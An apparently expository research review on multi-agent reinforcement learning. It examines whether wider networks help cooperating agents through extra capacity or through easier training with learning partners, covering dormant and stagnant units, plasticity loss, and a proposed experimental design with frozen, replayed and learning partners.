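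Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure the problem. (A neuron here is the same thing as a unit.) They score unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units by its average output relative to the rest of the layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|},$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the unit's output for input $x$. The unit is dormant if $s_i$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$. If four units have average outputs of 3.2, 0.7, 0.08 and 0.02, the layer's average is 1 and those numbers are also their scores. With a threshold of 0.1, the last two are dormant.

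The share of dormant units rose steadily as Sokar and colleagues trained agents on Atari games. To find out why, they removed the sources of change one at a time. In an image-recognition task with fixed labels, the dormant share fell during training. When they shuffled the labels from time to time, it rose, with a jump at each shuffle. They then trained game-playing agents on a fixed set of recorded games, so the inputs no longer depended on the agent. Dormant units still accumulated, but their number declined when the researchers also fixed the targets. Sokar and colleagues concluded that the main cause was moving targets rather than moving inputs.

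To test the effect on later learning, they also trained an agent with many dormant units to copy a better agent, and gave a fresh network the same task. The fresh network kept improving, while the experienced one got worse. A distillation test of network size should therefore start the student from fresh weights.

### Are dormant units the cause?

Nobody has settled whether dormant units cause the loss of plasticity or merely accompany it. ReDo, a method from Sokar and colleagues, periodically gives dormant units new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. It improved scores, which suggests that reviving these units is useful. But removing them didn't hurt performance, so they had been contributing almost nothing.

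According to Klein and colleagues, the evidence that non-stationarity matters is overwhelming, but how it harms a network is unclear. Some researchers dispute the emphasis on moving targets, arguing that a network can adapt to new targets by changing only its output layer, whereas new inputs may force it to relearn its internal features. Networks that have lost plasticity also tend to have large weights, duplicate features and sharply curved loss surfaces, and any of these could be the cause or a symptom. Taking more gradient steps per step of experience worsens plasticity loss, but Klein and colleagues think it isn't the cause, because the loss also occurs at ordinary settings.

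*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that counting dormant units works for simple networks but becomes less informative in complex ones. *PRIME* (2026), a study of cooperating drones, notes that a dormant unit may still receive a large gradient, in which case training may soon put it to use.

### Units that are active but barely change

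Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, looked for a different fault in cooperative learners. For each unit they divide the size of the gradient $g_i$ by the size of the incoming weights $w_i$:

$$u_i = \frac{\lVert g_i\rVert}{\lVert w_i\rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They average $u_i$ over time and divide it by the layer's average. A unit that scores below 0.25 is stagnant, and one that scores above 3 is volatile. For example, a unit with weights of size 10 and a gradient of size 0.01 has a ratio of about 0.001. If the layer averages 0.01, the unit's score is 0.1 and it is stagnant, however large its output is.

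The measure has two weaknesses. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before each step, so a unit's weights can still change when its gradient is small. The score is also relative to the layer, so if all the units in a layer slowed down together, none would count as stagnant.

Liu and colleagues' simplest experiment uses a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions and share the payoff. The agents learn five payoff matrices in turn, then return to the first. The first is presumably the matrix below, which the paper calls the base matrix.

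| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| Agent plays 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Agent plays 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In each of the other four matrices, one cell gives a reward of 12 and every other cell gives a penalty. The reward of 12 moves from the top right to the bottom left, then to the centre, then to the top left, so the agents have to give up their old choices at each switch.

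When QMIX agents returned to the first matrix, their error in estimating its payoffs levelled off well above where it had the first time. QMIX's monotonic constraint on how it combines values can't explain this, because each step down the matrix adds 3 and each step to the right adds 2, so the payoffs are a sum of one value per agent, which QMIX can represent exactly. Three of the other four matrices do break the constraint, so errors in the middle of the sequence are harder to interpret. By the time the agents returned, the average gradient was close to zero and the weights had grown much larger.

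The researchers found the same pattern in SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark. Teams of five fought a series of battles in which the unit types on both sides changed on a schedule. QMIX, QPLEX and a third method, DMIX, all did worse than agents trained on one task throughout. Liu and colleagues report that QMIX and QPLEX agents failed to regain their earlier performance on a task they had mastered, and did significantly worse than freshly initialised networks with the same training budget. The fresh networks were the same size, so a lack of capacity can't be the cause.

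A fresh agent might do better for reasons other than the state of its network. The paper doesn't say whether the agents kept their replay buffers and exploration rates when the task changed. The SMACv2 tasks changed every 500,000 steps, and the buffer held 5,000 battles. If a battle takes 50 steps, battles from the previous task would remain in the buffer for the first half of the next one. In the matrix game, agents that had already stopped exploring would keep sampling the same few cells. They could fit those cells well, with gradients near zero, and still misjudge the rest. A fresh agent that starts with plenty of exploration has an advantage in both cases.

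### Repairing the units without adding any

Experiments that intervene on particular units give better evidence that the network's own state matters. When Liu and colleagues stopped some of the mixing network's units from learning in the matrix game, the error rose with the number they froze. They also tried to repair stagnant units, using either ReDo's reset, which keeps the network the same size, or their own method, KNIFE. KNIFE freezes a copy of the faulty unit and adds a new unit that can learn, along with a frozen unit that cancels the new one's initial output, so the team's behaviour doesn't change at the moment of repair. The table gives win rates for QMIX in SMACv2.

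| Repair | Two tasks in alternation | One task throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 51.0% |
| ReDo on dormant units | 81.2% | 50.3% |
| ReDo on stagnant units | 88.0% | 55.2% |
| KNIFE on stagnant and volatile units | 91.2% | 60.9% |
| KNIFE on units that aren't stagnant | 77.5% | 46.1% |

Resetting stagnant units raised the win rate in the alternating tasks by 5.5 points without widening the network, so at least that much of the ordinary team's shortfall came from training. KNIFE raised the win rate more but also enlarged the network somewhat. The extra units alone can't explain its advantage, because applying the same procedure to healthy units made the team worse.

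The experimenters switched tasks abruptly, whereas a partner usually changes gradually and partly in response to the agent. The agents learned together in every condition, so the results don't show how much their adaptation to each other contributed. The last column is a closer test of partner drift because the task stayed the same. KNIFE still added about 10 points there, so ordinary training damaged the network too. But the damage could have come from the moving targets of Q-learning, which would occur even with a partner that never changed.

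### Where the damage occurs

An earlier study, *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Value Factorization* (Qin, Ma and colleagues, 2024), found dormant units even when the cooperative task never changed. It tracked QMIX and QPLEX on three StarCraft maps, with 3, 10 and 27 agents. The share of dormant units was high and rising in the mixing network, but stayed low in the networks that choose the agents' actions. The dormant share was larger on maps with more agents. More agents mean more changing partners, but also a larger mixing problem and a different battle, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partner change.

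Qin and colleagues varied one source of change directly. QMIX computes its targets with an older copy of the mixing network, and they refreshed this copy every 10, 50, 250 or 1,000 updates. More frequent refreshes made more units dormant. Liu and colleagues found something similar for stagnant units, although an intermediate interval of 200 steps worked best in their test. Both experiments changed how quickly the targets moved but not how partners learn, so they show that moving targets can damage a cooperative learner's network without showing whether changing partners also do.

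The location of the damage matters for the question of size because agents don't use the mixing network during play, so dormant or stagnant units in it can harm them only through training. Taking more gradient steps per step of experience usually harms plasticity in single agents. In *Higher Replay Ratio Empowers Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), however, a count of dormant units suggested that this posed little risk to recurrent agents' own networks in StarCraft.

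The problem also occurs in methods without a mixing network. KNIFE raised MAPPO's win rate from 18.8% to 25.4% across a sequence of tasks. Liu and colleagues applied it to both the actor and the critic, so the result doesn't show which of them needed the repair.

### Does width protect a network?

A wider network could help by providing spare units. In Liu and colleagues' test of different mixing networks, 45% of the units in the default design were stagnant after 3 million steps. Suppose the same share stagnates at every width and a team needs 30 adaptable units to follow its partners. A layer of 32 would have about 18 left and fail, while a layer of 64 would have about 35 and succeed. Width would then improve cooperation only by offsetting the effects of training dynamics.

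This argument's weak point is its assumption that wider networks lose the same share of their units. They might lose a larger share, or lose plasticity in some other way. In single-agent experiments on very large networks by Ma, Li and colleagues, the larger networks lost more plasticity. Idle weights are also evidently not always a useful reserve. Obando Ceron, Courville and Castro (*In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, 2024) found that gradually removing weights during training greatly improved value-based agents, leaving them with a small fraction of their original parameters.

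Liu and colleagues also compared KNIFE with Plasticity Injection, which freezes the last layers of a network and adds fresh ones beside them. In the alternating StarCraft tasks, Plasticity Injection increased the memory used in training from 293 to at least 630 megabytes, but the win rate rose only from 82.5% to between 82.6% and 84.5%. KNIFE reached 91.2% with 330 megabytes. Which units can learn seems to matter more than how many there are. However, this isn't a test of width, because Plasticity Injection freezes about as many units as it makes trainable.

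None of the experiments described here varies a network's width while controlling how much its partner changes. The idea that width protects cooperating agents from the effects of their partners' learning is therefore a plausible conjecture, with indirect evidence for and against it.

### When a moving partner helps

A partner that changes during training can also make an agent better. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a series of agents for two-player Hanabi. Level 0 plays random legal moves, and each level from 1 to 5 learns to play well with the level below it. A random player's moves reveal nothing about its intentions, so level 1 has to rely on the literal content of the hints, and the higher levels build on that.

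K-level training usually trains one level at a time and freezes it before starting the next, so every agent has a fixed partner. Hu and colleagues, who developed Other-Play, had tried k-level training in Hanabi but did not get high cross-play scores. Cui and colleagues instead trained all five levels at once, and each level fetched the latest version of the level below after every 50 gradient steps. Both methods used the same network design and trained each level for 24 hours. Cui and colleagues also trained an extra agent to play with all the levels as they developed, mostly the top two. Clone Bot, which copies human moves, served as an unfamiliar partner.

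| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5, levels trained in turn | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Level 5, levels trained together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Extra agent, levels trained together | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

With network size held constant, letting the partners change during training raised level 5's cross-play score by 5 points. Agents trained with fixed partners had overfit to them. When the levels were trained one after another, a level-5 agent scored 22.77 with its own level-4 partner but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. Training the levels together raised these scores to 23.47 and 23.16.

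Poor coverage seems to explain much of the difference. With unfamiliar level-4 partners, the agents trained in turn lost all their lives in about 20% of games, compared with 0.6% for those trained together, though the 20% figure varied enormously. In over 90% of these lost games, the agent predicted a gain from playing a card that lost the team its points and a loss from the safe alternatives, presumably because it had never learned the value of such situations.

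Cui and colleagues attribute the benefit to how partners change during training. Every level acts almost at random at first and becomes more predictable as it learns. An agent that trains throughout this process meets a wider range of situations. It also has less opportunity to pick up an arbitrary code, because the meaning of its partner's moves keeps shifting. The replay buffer probably adds to this effect, since it held about 131,000 games and each update could mix several versions of the partner. Such a mixture hid the value of passing in the onion example, but here it may have kept the agent from depending on any one version.

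The ladder leaves out mutual adaptation, the most troublesome part of learning together. Each level adjusts to the one below but never to the one above, so two levels can't strengthen a private convention by responding to each other, as self-play partners can. The changes also die down, since level 1 has a partner that never changes and each level settles after the one below it. The result therefore applies to partners that drift and then stabilise, and may not carry over to pairs that keep adapting to each other.

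The benefit of a changing partner may come from variety rather than from the change itself. Fictitious Co-Play produced more adaptable Overcooked agents by training them with partners frozen at three stages of their own training, so varied partners can help even when none of them changes. A ladder of agents that all train at once provides similar variety over time.

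## Which experiments would tell the two causes apart?

Suppose a team scores higher after a researcher widens an agent's network. There are three possible explanations:

- **Capacity:** no setting of the narrow network's weights plays well enough, whatever the partner does.
- **Easier training with any partner:** the narrow network could hold a good policy but is harder to train, even with a partner that never changes.
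- **Easier training with a learning partner:** the narrow network trains well with a partner that stays the same, but falls behind when the partner is learning too.

More than one of these explanations may be true, so an experiment should measure how much each contributes. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) gives a reason to consider learning partners separately. It argues that each agent's updates make its behaviour look noisy to its partner, and that under standard learning, cooperation collapses once this noise passes a threshold. The argument isn't about network size, but if wider networks behaved less erratically during training, the noise between pairs of them would be more likely to stay below the threshold.

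None of the experiments described here separates all three explanations in Hanabi or Overcooked. Two studies of single agents show how researchers could do it.

### Removing sources of error one at a time

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, studied Q-learning in eight tasks small enough to calculate the true value of every action, so they could replace parts of the algorithm with perfect versions. Ordinary deep Q-learning estimates values from a limited sample of experience. Their idealised version used the task's rules to update the value of every action in every situation at each step, so poor exploration and a lack of data couldn't affect it. Two further versions added back limited samples and then a replay buffer.

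Using the idealised version, the researchers varied the size of the network. For each size, they compared the values that training reached with the network's closest possible fit to the true values. The error of the closest fit reflects limited capacity, and any further error comes from training. Small networks had less accurate closest fits, and training often ended well short of them, so extra width helped with both problems. The comparison measures errors in values, though, and a network with less accurate values can still choose the best actions.

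Fu and colleagues also tested whether moving targets hurt learning, by blending each new target with the old one so that the targets moved more slowly. Most networks learned faster and performed better in the end with ordinary, fast-moving targets, but networks with only 4 or 16 units per layer did slightly better with slower ones. If a partner's learning also moves the targets, it might likewise hurt small networks more. But in this experiment the agent's own learning moved the targets, and the effect was small. The researchers concluded that non-stationarity alone didn't cause significant instability.

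Nobody can calculate the true value of every action in Hanabi, but researchers can still replace a difficult part of the problem with an easier one. For example, they can replace a learning partner with a fixed one to test whether the partner's learning causes the difficulty.

### Why recorded games won't do

One way to give narrow and wide learners the same changing partner would be to record the games from one training run and train both networks on the recordings. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney's *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows why this is risky. They trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive agent had the same kind of network and trained on the same data in the same order, but never chose an action during training. It generally did much worse. Since the networks were the same size,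 the passive agent's shortfall was a training gap.

The passive agent doesn't see the consequences of its own mistakes, so if it overrates an action that the active agent rarely takes, little in the data corrects it. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in over 75% of situations on average. The shortfall disappeared when half of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and even 10–20% reduced it substantially.

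Starting from a good policy didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers froze an agent partway through training and let a copy keep learning from the frozen agent's games. The copy started with the same weights, but its performance soon fell in all but the easiest games.

In simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the passive agent's shortfall was smaller with wider networks but larger with deeper ones. A wide Hanabi agent trained on recorded games might therefore beat a narrow one only because it learns better from recordings. The same effect could have contributed to Hidaoui and colleagues' results with recorded warehouse games.

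A better method is to save copies of the partner's network throughout one training run instead of recording the games. A new learner then plays live with each copy in turn, so it meets the same changing partner but generates its own data.

### Two widths and three partners

The experiment trains a narrow learner and a wide learner with each of three partners:

- A *learning* partner trains alongside the learner, so each adapts to the other.
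- A *replayed* partner is a series of saved copies from an earlier run. It changes during training but doesn't respond to the new learner.
- A *frozen* partner is the last copy from that earlier run, and stays the same throughout.

The partner's network should be wide in all six combinations. Otherwise, the researcher couldn't tell whether the learner's width or the partner's had made the difference. The partner also needs its own weights. Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi players shared one network, but a player can't share weights with a frozen partner and still learn. The researcher could add a seventh combination, with two narrow learners, to compare the results with those of an ordinary narrow team.

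After training, the researcher distils the wide learner's policy into a narrow network to test whether a network of that size can represent it. The table shows the scores expected if each cause were the only one. "High" means close to the wide learner's score with the same partner, and "low" means well below it.

| Learner and partner | Capacity | Easier training with any partner | Easier training with a learning partner |
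|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, learning partner | Low | Low | Low |
| Wide, learning partner | High | High | High |
| Narrow, replayed partner | Low | Low | Low if any change in the partner causes trouble, high if only mutual adaptation does |
| Wide, replayed partner | High | High | High |
| Narrow, frozen partner | Low | Low | High |
| Wide, frozen partner | High | High | High |
| Narrow copy of the wide policy | Low | High | High |

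The usual experiment covers only the first two rows, where all three explanations predict the same scores. If the narrow learner does well with the frozen partner, the narrow network has enough capacity, and its trouble with a learning partner must come from training. If it does badly even with the frozen partner, distillation can help distinguish limited capacity from difficult training.

If network size is the cause, the wide learner's advantage might even be larger with a frozen partner than with a learning one. A learning partner can settle on a convention simple enough for the narrow network, but a frozen partner can't simplify the one it has.

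### A worked example

These invented scores show how a researcher could read the results.

| Partner | Narrow learner | Wide learner | Gain from width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 16 | 21 | 5 |
| Replayed | 18 | 21 | 3 |
| Frozen | 20 | 21 | 1 |

Width adds 5 points with a learning partner and 1 with a frozen partner. The difference between these gains is called an interaction, and measures how much the effect of width depends on the partner:

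$$(21-16)-(21-20)=5-1=4.$$

The replayed partner helps to explain the 4-point drop in the gain from width. The gain falls from 5 points to 3 when the partner stops responding to the learner, and from 3 to 1 when the partner stops changing altogether.

The wide network still scores 1 point higher than the narrow one with the frozen partner, which could be because it has more capacity or because it is easier to train. Suppose a narrow copy of the wide policy scores 20.8 with the same partner. Limited capacity would then explain at most 0.2 of the 1-point gap, because a narrow network can score at least 20.8.

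The scores also show a training gap without any distillation. The narrow learner scored 20 with a frozen wide partner, so a team with one narrow and one wide network can score at least 20. The same kind of team scored only 16 when the partner was also learning, so the training gap is at least 4 points.

If width had added 5 points with every partner, the interaction would be zero, and there would be no sign that the partner's learning mattered. Distillation would then be needed to tell whether the narrow network was too small or just hard to train.

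### The closest experiment so far

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, varied both network width and partner learning in two simulated robot tasks. In the flocking task, robots fly in formation through wind, and one robot's wake shields the other. In the navigation task, each robot travels to its own goal. The learner used MAPPO with 128 or 512 units, and its partner either learned too or stayed fixed. The table gives the average return over all of training, from eight runs per combination.

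| Task and partner | 128 units | 512 units | Gain from width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking, learning partner | 0.463 | 0.604 | 0.141 |
| Flocking, fixed partner | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.051 |
| Navigation, learning partner | 0.894 | 0.877 | −0.017 |
| Navigation, fixed partner | 0.464 | 0.445 | −0.019 |

In flocking, a wider network helped more when the partner was learning (interaction 0.090, 95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.157), as we would expect if width makes it easier to train with a learning partner. In navigation, width made almost no difference with either partner. The interaction was 0.002, but its confidence interval ran from −0.134 to 0.160, so it could be as large as the one in flocking.

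An average over training can rise just because a network learns faster. But in flocking, the improvement from the start of training to the end shows the same pattern. Widening the network increased this improvement by 0.19 with a learning partner and by 0.08 with a fixed one.

The main problem is that the fixed partner was untrained, and a wide network's advantage may barely show when its partner can't do the task. Luo and Li point out that the two conditions differ in the partner's skill as well as in whether it responds. They also tried other partners with the 128-unit network. In flocking, its average return was 0.422 with a trained fixed partner, close to the 0.463 with a learning partner, although the first figure was uncertain. The partner's skill may therefore explain much of the difference between the fixed and learning conditions in the table.

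Their results with replayed partners also varied by task. In navigation, the 128-unit learner did about as well with a replayed partner (0.907) as with a learning one (0.894). In flocking, it averaged only 0.229 with a replayed partner. The width comparison didn't include replayed or trained fixed partners, and the researchers treated it as exploratory, so it gives only tentative support for the learning-partner explanation.

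### Choosing the frozen partner

Freezing the partner changes the task. Two learning players have to find a convention together, but a learner with a frozen partner only has to learn to respond to an existing one. In the worked example, the narrow learner might have scored 16 because it was bad at finding a convention, even if it could keep up with a changing partner.

The replayed partner only partly solves this problem. It changes throughout training, but it ends up with a convention that two other agents found. The difference between the learning and replayed conditions therefore reflects both the difficulty of finding a convention and the effects of mutual adaptation.

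The frozen partner should come from a successful wide run so that it already has a good convention. A partner from a poor narrow run might limit both learners to a low score and hide any benefit from width. The narrow and wide learners must also train with the same partner, because if each had a partner from a run of its own width, the partners' skill would vary with the learners' width.

It would be better to take frozen partners from several wide runs, rather than use just one, and train both a narrow and a wide learner with each. A single partner's convention might be especially easy or hard for a narrow network.

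An easy frozen partner can also hide a weakness in the narrow network. The maximum score in Hanabi is 25, so if both learners score above 24 with the frozen partner, extra width can add less than a point. The narrow network might struggle with any hard training problem, and the learning partner might have revealed this only by making the problem harder. Training both learners with a frozen partner that uses a more demanding convention would help to test this.

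The researcher has to decide how often to save a copy of the partner for replay. With only ten copies over 10 billion steps, the replayed partner would stay the same for a billion steps and then change abruptly. With a thousand copies, it would change every 10 million steps, which is closer to gradual learning.

### Making the comparison fair

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* recommends using the same network width for every algorithm in a given environment and tuning other settings, such as the learning rate. That makes sense for comparing algorithms. To compare widths, researchers need to tune the learning rate and entropy coefficient separately at each width, because values that suit one width may not suit another.

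Tuning can raise return as much as widening the network. In a separate experiment, Luo and Li tuned MAPPO's learning rate and entropy coefficient, then tested the chosen settings on new runs. The average return in flocking rose by 0.062, slightly more than the 0.051 gained by widening the network with a fixed partner.

The best settings may also depend on the partner. Large updates might work with a frozen partner but make a learner lose track of a partner that is also learning. Ideally, researchers would tune each combination of width and partner, trying the same number of settings for each. They should then train new runs with the chosen settings, because the best result in a search is often partly luck. For their main Hanabi results, Forkel and colleagues found that an entropy coefficient of 0.05 gave the best cross-play score, then trained four new runs with it to avoid selection bias.

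Both learners should have the same type of memory and the same number of layers. Their critics should also be the same size, so that any gain comes from the actor. Recurrent agents like those of Forkel and colleagues would first need separate networks for the actor and critic.

A wide learner uses much more computation per environment step than a narrow one, so researchers can't match the two on both experience and computation. A practical solution is to compare them after the same number of steps, then train the narrow learner until it has used as much computation as the wide one and compare them again.

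Continuing the runs would also show whether the narrow learner was only slower. Training length made a large difference when Luo and Li compared MAPPO with Disco103, an update rule that other researchers had developed using machine learning. In navigation, teams using Disco103 scored 1.10 points less than MAPPO teams after about 131,000 steps, but 0.09 points more after about 1.05 million. The small final lead is uncertain, but the early deficit had clearly disappeared.

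### Which scores to report

Researchers should report each learner's score with its training partner as well as its cross-play score, because the two can rank methods differently. In Overcooked's Cramped Room kitchen, Luo and Li's MAPPO agents averaged 18.5 with their training partners but only 3.0 with ten unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 agents scored 2.8 with their training partners and 10.0 with unfamiliar ones. Before training, the MAPPO agents had averaged 12.8 with the same ten partners, some of which were hand-written programs that could deliver soup with little help. After training, the MAPPO agents collided with their partners or blocked them far more often.

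A wider network could likewise improve the routine a pair develops in training while making the learner worse with other partners. The self-play score alone would show only the improvement.

Luo and Li also used a partner swap to find out which player had improved. They scored all four pairings of the trained or untrained learner with the trained or untrained partner. In an early navigation experiment, training improved the Disco103 team's score by 1.07. But with the untrained partner, the trained learner scored 0.12 less than the untrained learner. The team's improvement therefore came from the partner and from how the two trained agents worked together. The same test would show whether widening a learner's network improves the learner itself or mainly helps its partner improve.

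### How many runs would it take?

At a width of 512 units, two-player Hanabi teams already score about 24.5 out of 25 in self-play, which leaves little shortfall to explain. Before the main experiment, researchers therefore need a few preliminary runs at smaller widths to find where scores begin to drop by several points.

The number of runs then depends on how much scores vary between runs. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the interaction the researcher wants to detect. With $n$ runs per combination, each average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The interaction combines four averages, so its variance is $4\sigma^2/n$. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about

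$$n \approx \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{31.4\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per combination.

The table assumes that each run takes 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), the shortest time any of Forkel and colleagues' two-player Hanabi runs took. It also assumes the invented interaction of 4 points.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per combination | Runs for all six combinations | GPU-hours |
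|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8 | 48 | 1,920 |
| 3 points | 18 | 108 | 4,320 |
| 5 points | 50 | 300 | 12,000 |

Forkel and colleagues' self-play scores varied much less than this. They report a standard error of 0.02 over four runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.04 points. But their agents trained reliably, and narrow learners that fall several points short would probably vary more, as Bard and colleagues' early agents did.

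An interaction of 1 point takes 16 times as many runs to detect as one of 4 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting the 1-point interaction would take 126 runs per combination and about 30,000 GPU-hours in total.

Tuning could take more compute than the smallest version of the main experiment. Five learning rates and three entropy coefficients make 15 settings. Testing each setting once in all six combinations would take 90 full runs, or 3,600 GPU-hours. Shorter runs would take less compute, but the best setting early in training may not be the best later. These figures are rough because narrow networks may train faster and separate actors and critics may train more slowly. They also leave out distillation and any extra runs needed to supply partners.

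Neither more test games nor more cross-play pairings between the same agents would reduce the number of training runs needed. Forkel and colleagues played 5,000 games to estimate each score, which measures the trained agents precisely but doesn't show how well another training run would do.

Starting with Overcooked would take less compute, and Forkel and colleagues trained many more runs per setting there than in Hanabi. The Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit layouts look suitable because self-play agents have struggled with unfamiliar partners in them, though researchers would still need to find a width at which the narrow learner falls short.

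### What the experiment can't settle

The narrow copy could fail even if the narrow network is large enough. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained passive agents to copy the active agents' outputs, most of the shortfall disappeared, but some remained in certain games. The passive and active agents' networks had the same architecture, so limited capacity couldn't explain the remaining shortfall.

Training a wide copy in the same way is a useful check, but it doesn't fully separate the two causes. In Ostrovski and colleagues' control tasks, wider networks learned better from another agent's data, so a wide copy might succeed where a narrow one fails even if both are large enough to cooperate. Letting the copies play during training should reduce this problem but might not eliminate it.

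Tuning can't remove all doubt either, because the best learning rate depends on width. At each step, the Adam optimiser changes each of a unit's incoming weights by roughly the learning rate. For inputs like those the network has just trained on, many of these changes push the unit's output in the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.001 and every input equal to 1, one step can change the output by up to 0.064 with 64 inputs and 0.256 with 256 inputs. At the same learning rate, the wider network's behaviour can therefore change about four times as much per step.

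Maximal-update parametrisation corrects for this by adjusting each layer's starting weights and learning rate to suit its width, so that one step changes the layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width. With Adam, for example, it divides the hidden layers' learning rate by four when their width quadruples. Researchers can then tune a small network and use much the same settings for a large one.

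This would make the comparison fairer and reduce the compute needed for tuning. But researchers developed the method mainly for supervised learning, so anyone using it here would need to check that the settings carry over when partners are learning. The method also can't rule out that the narrow learner would have succeeded with an optimiser or schedule that nobody tried.

The two causes can overlap, because training can leave a network with fewer useful units than its width suggests. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counted the active units in a layer of networks that had learned to play Pong. The networks scored well with 32, 64 or 128 units in that layer, but only 3 to 14 were active. Two runs with 128 units ended with 5 and 14 active units. This was a small single-agent test, but it shows that width can be a poor guide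 to how much of a network a policy uses.

A narrow network left with too few useful units has a training gap under the definitions used here, but either widening the network or using a better training method might close the gap.

A network may also need more capacity to learn a policy than to hold it. Fu and colleagues suggest this as a reason why training left small networks short of their closest fit. Q-learning builds each set of value estimates from the previous one, so the network may have to represent all the intermediate estimates as well as the final ones. Similarly, two agents learning together may end up with a simple convention, but each may first have to respond well to many versions of its partner, and a narrow network might be too small for that stage. In that case, distillation would succeed because it skips the stage, but ordinary training would still require a larger network.
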